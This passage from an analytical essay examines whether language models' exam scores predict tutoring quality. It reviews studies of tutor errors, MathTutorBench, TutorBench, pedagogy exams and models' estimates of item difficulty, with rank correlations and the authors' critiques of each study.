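The teacher studies support a minimum requirement for subject mastery, and early chatbots did not meet it. Pardos and Bhandari generated hints with the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5. For 32 percent of 75 algebra and statistics problems, the hint contained a wrong answer and wrong working. They then generated ten responses to each problem and kept the most common answer. This technique, called self-consistency, can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. It reduced the error rate to between 0 and 2 percent in algebra but only to 13 percent in statistics.

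In Pardos and Bhandari's trial, 274 adults from an online work platform practiced with ChatGPT's hints, with human tutors' hints or with none. Those with ChatGPT's hints improved significantly more than those without hints, and the difference between ChatGPT's hints and the human ones was not significant. But they had removed every faulty hint beforehand, so the trial measured what people learn from correct worked solutions, not how errors would have affected learning.

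Newer models solve such problems far more reliably, but a tutor can also be wrong about the student's work. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, studied a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich in which an early version of GPT-4 wrote feedback for 70 students. The platform gave the model the correct solutions and the scoring guidelines, which is as good as having a perfect exam score. Even so, about 7 percent of the 2,389 feedback messages, or more than two per student, contained errors, ranging from technical slips to misleading explanations of concepts. The study counted feedback that might merely confuse a beginner as an error, and a current model would probably do better.

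*EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up for their classes, defines two errors a chatbot can make in judging a student's work. In a missed error, the chatbot overlooks or approves a mistake, as when a student writes 7 × 8 = 54 and the chatbot congratulates the student. In a false error, it marks a correct answer as wrong. A model that gets 7 × 8 right on every exam could still make either error.

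Human staff make mistakes too, and recent models compare well with them. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) uses 170 questions that students had asked in a Python course. An LLM judge scored each reply from 0 to 5 by how well it covered the teaching points in an expert's answer. The course staff's replies averaged 2.9, and Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 3.3. All but one of the recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic beat the staff, though the gains became small among the strongest models.

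A reply can lose points for omissions as well as for errors, so these scores are not error rates. The judge is also imprecise. It matched an expert's score exactly in 55 percent of test cases, though it was usually within a point. About 18 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's replies scored below 3, compared with 35 percent of the staff's. Van Mullem and colleagues still had a teacher check and edit each draft before the student saw it, because the models sometimes made things up or gave away solutions.

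### Whether students notice

An error does less harm if the student catches it, but students may not. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) raises the concern that learners treat fluent wording as a sign of correctness, and language models are fluent even when they are wrong. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) gives examples of errors from computer science courses, including one where the assistant misread a formula and got the wrong result. The study argues that such errors are especially hard for students to detect when they are already confused. Those students are also the most likely to ask for help. A human teaching assistant who is unsure can recheck the work or ask the instructor.

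There is less evidence on what students do with a model's answers. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tracked whether students adopted or corrected a model's wrong answers in Python and in game theory, where the model was less accurate. In one recorded exchange, a participant copied a wrong answer. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) found in a small user study that chatbot output helped students on some tasks and hindered them on others.

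A cleaner experiment would randomly assign students a faulty or a correct explanation, then test them all later without the AI. The ChatGPT hint trial used most of this design, but its organizers screened out errors, as any school would want.

### The arithmetic of a session

An error rate that looks small on an exam adds up over a conversation. If a tutor makes 30 factual statements in a session, and each is independently correct with probability p, the chance of at least one error is 1 − p^30.

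| Accuracy per statement | Sessions with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 95% | 79% |
| 98% | 45% |
| 99% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 3% |

A rise in accuracy from 98 to 99 percent prevents more than four in ten of the faulty sessions here, although it looks trivial on a leaderboard. To keep faulty sessions below 5 percent, the tutor would need more than 99.8 percent accuracy per statement.

Real errors are correlated, however, because a tutor that misreads a problem will probably get the next few statements wrong too. If errors always came in runs of five, the session would consist of six blocks, and 99 percent accuracy would produce an error in about 6 percent of sessions instead of 26. But each session with an error would then contain at least five wrong statements, and a student may find it harder to doubt several statements that agree with one another.

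Errors also cluster by topic, as ChatGPT's did in statistics. Suppose that nine sessions in ten are on topics where the tutor is 99.9 percent accurate, and the tenth is on a topic where it is 91 percent accurate. Average accuracy is still 99 percent, and only about 12 percent of all sessions contain an error, but 94 percent of sessions on the weak topic do. Every student in a class studying that topic may hear the same mistake.

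An exam score also can't simply stand in for p, because most exam items check a final answer, while many of a tutor's statements are about what a particular student has written.

### How much mastery is enough

Tutoring requires mastery of the subject, but not all of it has to come from the model. In the hint trial, researchers filtered out wrong solutions, the Munich platform supplied correct ones, and in the Python course a teacher checks the drafts. Mastery alone is not enough, as Ms. Daniels and the Munich feedback both show.

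No single percentage marks the point where further exam gains stop mattering. The results for first and third grade suggest that this point comes earlier for easy material than for hard material. If a model already solves linear equations every time, a better score on olympiad problems doesn't help a class studying linear equations. Higher accuracy on the topics the class is studying is useful even beyond 99 percent, as long as it improves what the tutor tells students. It stops doing so when most of the remaining errors are about the student's work, as in Munich, where the model already had the answers. A school in that position would learn more from checking a sample of the tutor's replies than from comparing exam scores.

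## Do models that solve more problems tutor better?

Researchers can compare solving and tutoring without recruiting students by giving the same models a problem-solving test and a tutoring test. If exam scores predict tutoring skill, the models that solve the most problems should also write the best replies to a stuck student. Several tutoring benchmarks now publish enough results to check this, but their makers rarely do.

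### How MathTutorBench scores a tutor

In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on solving problems, understanding a student's work and writing a tutor's next reply. For solving, they used 1,319 word problems from GSM8K and counted correct final numbers. They call this kind of test saturated and contaminated, but they use it to measure subject knowledge for comparison with the teaching tasks. In a related task, the model breaks a solution into guiding questions, and a program compares the wording of those questions with that of reference questions.

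The test of understanding uses 2,004 student solutions, half of them with a mistake. The model must decide whether each solution is correct and find the first wrong step. F1, the score for the yes-or-no decision, combines the share of flagged solutions that are wrong with the share of wrong solutions that the model flags. GPT-4o scored 0.67, the same as a program that called every solution wrong would. In another task, the model reads a conversation in which a student has proposed a wrong answer, and must still reach the right one. Llama 3.1 70B solved 91 percent of problems on its own but only 19 percent after reading a student's wrong attempt. GPT-4o fell from 90 percent to 84 percent.

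In the scaffolding task, the model reads a problem and a conversation, then writes what the teacher should say next. The task has 1,150 conversations of about three turns and 327 longer ones of nearly six. The basic prompt is an instruction to reply as an experienced and caring math teacher. A longer prompt lists good teaching behaviors, such as asking guiding questions and not overwhelming the student.

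Many different replies would be good, so there is no single answer key for grading them. Macina and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a small language model that reads a conversation and a reply and rates the reply's quality with a single number. The training data was about 8,100 pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. In 3,615 pairs, the preferred reply is a teacher's question that probes or focuses the student's thinking, and the rejected one is the written-out solution. In the rest, the preferred reply is the one that human annotators judged to meet more of eight criteria, such as locating the mistake and not revealing the answer.

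Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Take the student who wrote 3x + 4 = 21. Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to "What does the 3 in front of the bracket multiply?" and −0.5 to "3x + 12 = 21, so x = 3." The difference is 1.7, σ is about 0.85, and the loss is only 0.17. If the scores were the other way round, the loss would be 1.87, and training would push them toward the right order. (Macina and colleagues also tried a version that demands a wider gap when one reply is much better than the other, but it was no more accurate.)

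They checked the result on 482 replies by novice online tutors, each of which an expert had revised. The reward model scored the expert's version higher in 84 percent of cases. Ordinary language models used as judges did so in less than 70 percent. Existing reward models trained on people's preferences among chatbot replies did only slightly better than chance, so what people prefer in a chatbot evidently differs from what expert tutors do.

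A model's scaffolding score is its win rate, the share of conversations in which its reply gets a higher score from the reward model than the reply a human teacher wrote at the same point.

### Eight models, ranked twice

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, solves 88 percent of the problems and wins 6 percent of the scaffolding comparisons. Llama 3.2 3B solves 60 percent and wins 64 percent. Anyone who chose between the two by solving score would pick the far worse tutor.

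A rank correlation can show the overall pattern across all eight models, which two rows can't. To calculate it, we rank the models from 1 to 8 on each measure, giving tied models the average of their ranks. Then we square the difference d between each model's two ranks.

| Model | Solving | Rank | Scaffolding | Rank | d² | Longer dialogues | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 94% | 1 | 64% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 66% | 1 | 0 |
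| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 2 | 63% | 3 | 1 | 49% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 3 | 50% | 5 | 4 | 46% | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 4 | 6% | 8 | 16 | 5% | 8 | 16 |
| SocraticLM | 73% | 5 | 39% | 6 | 1 | 28% | 7 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 6 | 61% | 4 | 4 | 46% | 3.5 | 6.25 |
| ScienceTutor | 62% | 7 | 37% | 7 | 0 | 38% | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 8 | 64% | 1.5 | 42.25 | 45% | 5 | 9 |
| Sum | | | | | 68.5 | | | 36.5 |

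Spearman's formula for n models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

With n = 8, the denominator is 504, so ρ = 1 − 411/504 = 0.18 for short dialogues and ρ = 1 − 219/504 = 0.57 for longer ones. A ρ of 1 would mean that the two rankings agree completely, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

Both correlations are positive. Macina and colleagues conclude that subject expertise trades off against teaching, but a general trade-off would make the correlations negative. LearnLM, Google's version of Gemini for education, has the best solving score, ties for first on short dialogues and is well ahead on longer ones.

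The numbers are also very uncertain. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and neither does. By a standard approximation, the result for short dialogues is compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Leaving out just Llama 3.2 3B raises it from 0.18 to 0.64. Leaving out the three small specialized models instead (Qwen2.5-Math, SocraticLM and ScienceTutor) gives 0.13 for short dialogues and 0.97 for longer ones, but the 0.97 comes from only five models, selected after the results were known.

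The eight models are also not independent, since three are Llamas and SocraticLM is a retrained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It is also unclear whether one model is GPT-4o, as listed in the results table, or the smaller GPT-4o-mini, as listed in the description of the experiment. Eight models from around 2024 are enough to show that a strong solver may be a poor tutor and that a weak solver may write good hints, but not how closely the two skills correlate in general or whether they correlate in current models.

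The three Llamas are useful to compare because they come from one company and went through similar training. From the smallest to the largest, solving rises from 60 to 70 to 91 percent, with almost no measurable gain in scaffolding. In short dialogues, scaffolding goes from 64 to 61 to 63. In longer dialogues it goes from 45 to 46 to 49, but with only 327 conversations, that rise could be chance.

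Instructions made much more difference, at least for one model. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o's win rate rose from 50 to 82 percent on short dialogues, the highest of the eight, and from 46 to 70 percent on longer ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose only from 6 to 7 percent. The correlation between solving and scaffolding in short dialogues was also higher with the longer prompt, at 0.50 compared with 0.18. The basic prompt tests what a model does by default, which may be a poor guide to what it can do when a developer has told it how to teach.

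The reward model also affects the result. Many of its rejected examples are written-out solutions, so a model that answers every student with a full solution is almost bound to lose. A model trained for mathematics probably does this. If so, its 6 percent is good evidence of answer leakage, which is a serious fault, but little evidence of how clear its explanations are.

### Newer models on harder tests

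Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025) wanted *TutorBench* to be hard enough that models would not already score near the maximum when it was released. Its 1,490 samples cover six science, mathematics and computing subjects at high-school and Advanced Placement level, and 828 include images, such as photographs of handwritten work. In some samples, the model must explain an idea again to a student who did not understand the first explanation. In others, it assesses a student's solution or gives a hint that doesn't reveal the answer.

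Subject experts wrote between 3 and 39 pass-or-fail criteria for each sample, 15,220 in all, and an LLM judge checks the reply against them. Critical criteria have a weight of 5, lesser ones 1, and serious faults −5. The score for a sample is the total weight of the criteria the reply meets, including those for faults, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

Suppose the sample is the student's faulty equation. A hint earns 5 points for finding the error in distribution, 1 for asking a guiding question and 1 for sounding encouraging, and it loses 5 points if it reveals that x = 3. A reply that meets all these criteria scores 7/7. If the same reply also gives the answer, which would earn the mark on an exam, its score falls to 2/7, or 29 percent.

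At release, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 55.65 percent, and GPT-5 had 55.33 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Scale Labs infers on its *TutorBench* page that even the strongest model fails nearly half of the essential tutoring criteria, but this is true only of a deliberately difficult selection of samples. Before release, Srinivasa and colleagues tried each sample on five leading models and kept it only if at least three of them scored below 50 percent. The results therefore describe tutoring situations that strong models of 2025 handled badly, and don't measure how often such situations occur. The selection may also put those five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a disadvantage against models that weren't used to choose the samples.

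Meta's Muse Spark tops the current leaderboard with 68.55 percent, 12 points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro is still third, ahead of many newer models. The leading models of late 2026 are not on the list.

| Developer | TutorBench scores, older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 36.1, GPT-5 55.3, GPT-5.2 53.5, GPT-5.4 Pro 56.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.7, Gemini 3 Pro 53.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.0 |
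| Anthropic (thinking versions) | Claude Opus 4 49.7, Opus 4.1 50.8, Opus 4.5 51.2, Opus 4.6 53.7 |

Each score has a margin of error of about one point. GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4o, and models generally improved at exams between those two releases. After that, OpenAI's scores barely changed, Google's fell slightly and Anthropic's rose slowly. Knowing that a model is newer, and presumably better at exams, would help someone choose between GPT-4o and GPT-5 but not between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

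### Does a teachers' exam predict better?

Ordinary exams may test the wrong subject. Shulman proposed examining teachers on how to teach, and a benchmark can do the same with models. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions from the exams that Chile's education ministry sets for teachers. Its Pedagogy Benchmark has 920 questions on general pedagogy and 223 on special educational needs. In one question, preschoolers are learning to communicate the properties of natural things, and the test-taker must choose the child who has met the objective. The correct answer is the girl who rubs some seeds in her hands and says "Prickly," not the one who silently collects leaves.

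The 97 models scored between 28 and 89 percent on the general questions. Lelièvre and colleagues estimate that Chilean teachers would average about 50 percent, though they had results only for whole exam papers, not individual questions. They also removed about a tenth of the questions because most of the models they tried got them wrong and they found flaws on inspection. This was reasonable, but they may also have removed sound questions that were merely hard for models.

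They did not examine how the scores relate to MMLU or other general exams, and they acknowledge that the test may partly measure general knowledge and skill at multiple choice. LearnLM-1.5-Pro's results suggest that it does. Google tuned this model for teaching, and its default scaffolding on MathTutorBench was better than GPT-4o's, but it scored slightly lower on the teachers' exam, with 77.3 percent to GPT-4o's 78.3.

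Still, the six models that appear in the main results of both the exam and TutorBench rank in the same order on each.

| Model | Pedagogy Benchmark | TutorBench, text-only samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 87.4% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.7% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.3% | 39.1% |

If the two tests were unrelated, this would happen once in 720 times. Some luck was still involved, because the top four are within about two points of one another on the teachers' exam. The two teams may also have run different versions or settings of the same model. The safest reading is that both tests separate the stronger general models of early 2025 from the weaker ones.

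Lee and colleagues, whose list of teaching roles came up earlier, are the only team here to have correlated teaching performance with subject exam scores. They gave seven models from late 2025 questions from C-Eval and from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. An LLM judge also marked the models' work as tutors, coaches and simulated learners. The correlation between exam scores and the judge's marks was −0.58, so the models that did better on the exams were, if anything, worse in these roles. Scores on questions about pedagogy, most of them from the Pedagogy Benchmark, did not predict the judge's marks either (−0.35).

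Most of what looks like the best evidence for a trade-off comes from one model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on subject knowledge (66 percent) and the highest for tutoring and coaching (8.88 out of 10). Without it, the correlation is −0.26, which means very little with six models. The judge hardly distinguished between the seven models on tutoring, scoring them all between 8.45 and 8.88.

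TutorBench also ranks three of these models differently. Lee and colleagues' judge put Claude Opus 4.5 first, GPT-5.2 second and Gemini 3 Pro third. On TutorBench, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are almost level and Claude Opus 4.5 is behind both. For these three models, exam scores correlate positively with one measure of tutoring and negatively with the other. Whether models that solve more problems tutor better therefore depends on which benchmark is used to measure tutoring.

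### Knowing what to do and doing it

A multiple-choice question about teaching describes the situation neatly and lists the options. In *Are Agents Ready to Teach?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much performance drops when a model has to act. Their benchmark, EduAgentBench, has 50 tasks on pedagogical judgment, 40 on tutoring over several turns and 60 on work in a simulated course-management system.

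In the judgment tasks, the model receives all the relevant evidence and must reach a conclusion, such as which misconception explains a set of answers. The tutoring tasks start with hard problems, some of them from exam-style benchmarks. Chen and colleagues turned each problem into a scene with a simulated student who has a particular misconception and mood. The model's score depends on its individual replies, the course of the conversation and changes in the simulated student.

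Where possible, the evaluation also tests learning. A weak language model attempts a problem, reads the tutoring conversation, and then tries a different problem on the same idea. If the tutor only gave the answer to the first problem, the weak model has little it can use on the second.

Eleven models passed an average of 89.6 percent of the judgment tasks, but only 35.7 percent of the tutoring tasks and 32.7 percent of the course-management tasks. Chen and colleagues report no correlation with general exams. Their results give a rank correlation of 0.35 between judgment and tutoring. GPT-5.4 passed 98 percent of the judgment tasks and 32.5 percent of the tutoring tasks, while the older GPT-4.1 passed 76 percent and 37.5 percent.

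These differences are smaller than they look. GPT-4.1 passed 15 of the 40 tutoring tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 13. A reply had to reach a threshold to pass, and the models' average marks were close, at 0.659 for GPT-4.1 and 0.636 for GPT-5.4. The evidence for a gap between judgment and tutoring is much stronger, because all eleven models did far worse at tutoring. Part of that gap may only reflect a stricter pass mark on the tutoring tasks, but it still shows that a high score on questions about teaching doesn't prove a model can teach.

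*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* compares seven language models with expert and novice tutors who replied to the same mistakes in 296 conversations. Annotators had marked each reply from 0 to 2 on each of four points: whether it recognized the mistake, located it, gave guidance and made clear what to do next. The study compared each reply with the average of all the replies to the same student, so no tutor gained from easier cases.

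Larger models generally did better and came close to the experts, while Phi-3, a lightweight model, was about as weak as the novices. Mistral 7B was an exception, a small model that did consistently well, as did Claude Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. GPT-4 was good at diagnosing mistakes but weaker at telling students what to do next, where the experts had their greatest advantage.

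The study gives no exam scores, but it suggests what a good solver may lack as a tutor. Replies earned higher marks when they pressed the student to check an answer or explain their reasoning, and models generally did this less than experts. Length made no detectable difference, and more polite replies scored slightly lower. A reply such as "That is a good try" doesn't help a student find the error. The study tested early models, and its conversations come from the same two collections that MathTutorBench used, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

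### A real trade-off, or narrow training?

There are two ways to explain a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Solving and teaching may compete, so that a model gets worse at one as it gets better at the other. Or the model's developer may have trained it so heavily on finished solutions that it no longer converses well. In that case, a strong model with broad training should not have the problem.

To tell these apart, one would compare models of the same size and family that solve problems equally well but were trained differently. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) includes such pairs among the models it tests on KMP-Bench, a benchmark covering mathematics from kindergarten to eighth grade. In the dialogue test, a model continues one of 4,600 tutoring conversations, following instructions that name a teaching principle, such as questioning, feedback or practice. An LLM judge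 compares the reply with a reference reply on several criteria, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. A separate test measures how well the model solves increasingly difficult follow-up problems.

| Model | Training | Solving | Tutoring dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | General | 82.2 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Mathematics | 83.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 71.0 | 54.7 |
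| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 76.1 | 23.6 |
| KMP-LM-7B | Mathematics, then tutoring and general chat | 77.5 | 37.0 |

Of the two largest models, the one with general training scores only one point lower than the mathematical model in problem solving, but nearly twice as high in dialogue. The one-point difference is too small for a trade-off between the two abilities to explain the gap in dialogue. Size can't explain it either, because the general 7B model solves fewer problems than the mathematical model ten times its size but scores 24 points higher in dialogue.

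Shi and colleagues also retrained the mathematical 7B base model on 150,000 tutoring dialogues mixed with 208,000 samples of general instructions and chat. The resulting model, KMP-LM-7B, scored 13.4 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B in dialogue and 1.4 points higher in solving. Retraining the same base model on two older tutoring datasets lowered its solving score to 53.5 and 57.7, and one of those versions was worse in dialogue too. Training a model to tutor can therefore reduce its solving ability, as Macina and colleagues saw in SocraticLM, but this depends on the training data. KMP-LM-7B is still well behind the ordinary 7B model in dialogue, so the retraining restored only part of the dialogue ability lost in mathematical training.

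GPT-4o's results on MathTutorBench support the same conclusion. Its win rate rose by 32 points when the prompt described good teaching, and a prompt doesn't change what a model has learned about mathematics. GPT-4o could already teach as well as solve problems, but by default it solved them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained almost nothing from the same prompt, as one would expect if narrow training had also made it worse at following instructions.

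The rewards developers use in training can still create some conflict between solving and teaching. Suppose a company trains an AI tutor on simulated students and rewards it whenever the student gets the right answer. Telling the student that x = 3 earns the reward every time, while asking a good question earns it only when the student works out the rest. Training on this reward alone would favor leaking answers, and a better solver would have more correct answers to leak. The developer can avoid this by penalizing leaked answers, as TutorBench does in its scoring, or by rewarding the tutor when the student solves a new problem, like the one Chen and colleagues give their weak model.

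Training a model specially for education doesn't guarantee an advantage over general models. Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models* describes ELBench, which compared two education models with seven leading general ones. Neither education model ranked first in either of the parts about education. On KMP-Bench, LearnLM-2.0-Flash scored much higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash at questioning (73.5 to 50.8) but lower at explanation (42.7 to 49.9). The education tuning seems to have made LearnLM ask more and explain less, which helps some students more than others.

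The evidence favors narrow training as the explanation for the extreme cases, but that doesn't mean the best solver among strong general models is the best tutor. Across the ten models evaluated on both of Shi and colleagues' tests, the rank correlation between solving and dialogue scores is 0.31, and among the five general-purpose models it is about zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest solving score of those five and tied for the lowest dialogue score. This result needs caution because the same model wrote most of the benchmark's material and was also the judge. Its replies may have seldom beaten the reference replies because the two were so similar.

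A school choosing between two leading general models therefore has little reason to prefer the one that scores a few points higher on an exam. It should be wary of a model tuned only for mathematics, however high its score. It should also compare the candidates using the teaching instructions it plans to use, since teaching instructions moved GPT-4o from fifth place to first on MathTutorBench.

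## Can a model that finds an exam easy see where a student struggles?

Teaching instructions can make a model ask questions instead of giving answers, but they don't specify what to ask. The student who wrote 3x + 4 = 21 subtracted 4 correctly, so a question about subtraction would be wasted. Knowing what students at this level usually find hard, and which mistakes they tend to make, helps the tutor choose a better question. The tutor also has to work out what this student finds hard, which may be something else.

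For Shulman, knowing what makes a topic difficult was part of knowing how to teach it. Exam scores don't measure that knowledge, and a model that solves every exam question might even have less of it.

### Why ability can hide difficulty

The Rasch model shows how this could happen. It is the simplest form of item response theory, without the earlier formula's terms for guessing and for how sharply an item separates candidates:

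P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

The chance that a candidate answers an item correctly depends only on the gap between the candidate's ability θ and the item's difficulty β. The chance is one half when the two are equal, and it rises as ability moves above difficulty.

If two exam items have difficulties of −1 and 1, a student with an ability of 0 has a 73 percent chance of answering the first correctly and a 27 percent chance of answering the second correctly. A model with an ability of 5 has chances of 99.8 and 98.2 percent. Because the model's chances are almost the same on both items, its mistakes contain little information about what students find hard.

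Teachers can solve every item too, but they have learned where students struggle by marking hundreds of papers. A language model may have picked up similar knowledge from textbooks and teachers' writing, and researchers can test whether it has.

### Ranking questions by difficulty

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models the questions and correct answers from four exams and asked how difficult each question was. They compared the estimates with difficulty values from real test takers. The exams were the US medical licensing exam (667 questions), a Cambridge test of English reading (793), SAT Reading and Writing (1,338) and SAT Math (1,385). The difficulty values for the SAT questions were only easy, medium or hard.

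The average rank correlation between the models' estimates and human difficulty was 0.28. If estimates and difficulty both followed bell curves, a model with this correlation would put about 59 of every 100 pairs of questions in the right order, compared with 50 for guessing. The average was highest on SAT Math (0.41) and lowest on the medical exam (0.13).

The table shows seven of the models. The share of questions solved is an average over the four exams, including runs in which the model played a student.

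| Model | Questions solved | Correlation with human difficulty, all exams | SAT Math only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 0.04 | 0.03 |

GPT-5 solved the most questions but came tenth at judging their difficulty, and the older GPT-4.1 came first. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between solving questions and judging difficulty is 0.86, because the small, old models are bad at both. Among the ten best solvers it is only 0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Being able to solve the questions seems to help up to a point, after which a better exam score is little guide to how well a model judges difficulty. Li and colleagues conclude that high performance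 often gets in the way of estimating difficulty, which is more than their figures support.

The stronger models also agreed more with one another than with students, and their difficulty estimates clustered toward the easy end. This limits how much a developer can gain by combining estimates from several models. Averaging the best models' estimates raised the correlation in SAT Math from 0.56 to 0.66, but on the medical exam, adding more models soon made the result worse.

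Li and colleagues did not ask teachers to make the same estimates. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that expert judges' ratings tend to agree only moderately with measured difficulty. The models may therefore have done poorly partly because difficulty is hard to estimate.

The researchers also had the 21 models take the exams, and fitted the Rasch model to their answers as if they were a class of students. The resulting difficulties correlated with human difficulty at between 0.13 and 0.39, about the same as an average model's direct estimates. The exams were too easy for this class, and the Rasch model can't estimate how easy an item is if every candidate solves it. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70 percent were solved by more than nine in ten models, compared with 32 percent in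 SAT Math.

### Wrong order or wrong level

A tutor that picks the next exercise has to estimate which of two problems is harder. It also has to estimate how many students will fail a problem, so that it can decide when to slow down. A model can get the order roughly right and still underestimate how many students will fail each problem.

Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had ten models rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, on a scale from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings had the highest rank correlation with the official difficulty values, at 0.37. On average, every model rated the questions too easy, o3 by about three points and most of the others by about one. Adding a constant to o3's ratings reduced its typical error from 3.5 points to 1.8, but a constant can't correct the order in which a model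 ranks the questions. Giving every question the average difficulty came closer to the official values than any model's ratings did.

The size of the underestimate depends partly on how Brant and colleagues chose to convert the official values to a ten-point scale. The models also worked from English translations, with written descriptions in place of pictures, which may have lowered the correlations.

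The researchers also told four of the models which country the students came from. The average ratings for seven countries, including Finland and the Dominican Republic, differed by only about a third of a point, and the differences did not consistently match how well students in those countries perform. A tutor that rates a problem the same for everyone will misjudge it for many students, even if the rating is right on average.

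The tendency to call everything easy is stronger in some newer models. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. The table shows how often three models chose "easy" for the 217 questions in the test set.

| Actual difficulty | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
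|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55% | 100% | 96% |
| Medium | 7% | 89% | 92% |
| Hard | 5% | 57% | 57% |

GPT-5 did not label any question hard, but the rank correlation between its labels and the actual levels was 0.46, not far below GPT-4.1's 0.50 at default settings. (GPT-4.1 reached 0.60 with the randomness of its output turned down, the setting used for its figures in the table.) GPT-5's labels therefore contained some information about which questions were harder, but its thresholds for "medium" and "hard" were much too high. Having GPT-5 reason for longer made its labels worse.

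The most accurate system was ConvBERT, a small language model trained on about a thousand questions of known difficulty. It scored 0.63 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.58. That difference is small for 217 questions, but it suggests that data from real students can make up for much weaker general ability. The study shares authors, and probably many questions, with Li and colleagues' study, so it does not independently confirm those findings.

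Tutors also need to know how students go wrong. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, had 18 open models answer Cambridge reading questions and questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a representative sample of American students. They adjusted the models' confidence to match the students' as closely as possible, then compared the probability a model gave each answer option with the share of students who chose it.

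On the easiest Cambridge questions, the correlation between a model's confidence in the right answer and students' success rate was between 0.32 and 0.56. It was generally weaker on the NAEP questions, and on some fourth-grade history questions the models were more confident where students did worse. Hardly any model predicted students' choices better than a baseline that assumed students were equally likely to choose each wrong option. A tutor with this weakness would be no better prepared for 17/3 than for any other wrong answer to 3(x + 4) = 21. The models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

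### Asking a model to play a weak student

If a model underestimates difficulty because it is too able, it might help to tell it to answer like a weak student. Li and colleagues tried this, but the models still answered correctly. GPT-5's score on SAT Math fell only from 92.4 to 91.4 percent, and GPT-4.1's score on the medical exam rose by a point.

Role-play changed the models' difficulty estimates more, but any single role could improve or worsen them. Averaging GPT-5's estimates over all the roles raised their correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, which Li and colleagues attribute to random errors canceling out. That may not fully explain GPT-5's gain, because its rank correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when Wang and colleagues had it play a weak student. The correlation fell slightly when it played a good student. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse as a weak student than with no role.

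Simulating a whole class has worked much better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 631 NAEP mathematics questions for grades 4, 8 and 12. They first asked models directly what percentage of students would solve each question, but the answers had close to zero correlation with the real percentages. Then they had each model answer every question as 300 different students: 75 "below basic," 105 "basic," 75 "proficient" and 45 "advanced." They gave the model a description of what students at each level can do, and used the share of simulated students who succeeded as the estimate.

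Combining three Gemma models gave correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose those three models for doing best on the same questions. Averaging all ten models, with no such selection, still gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.74.

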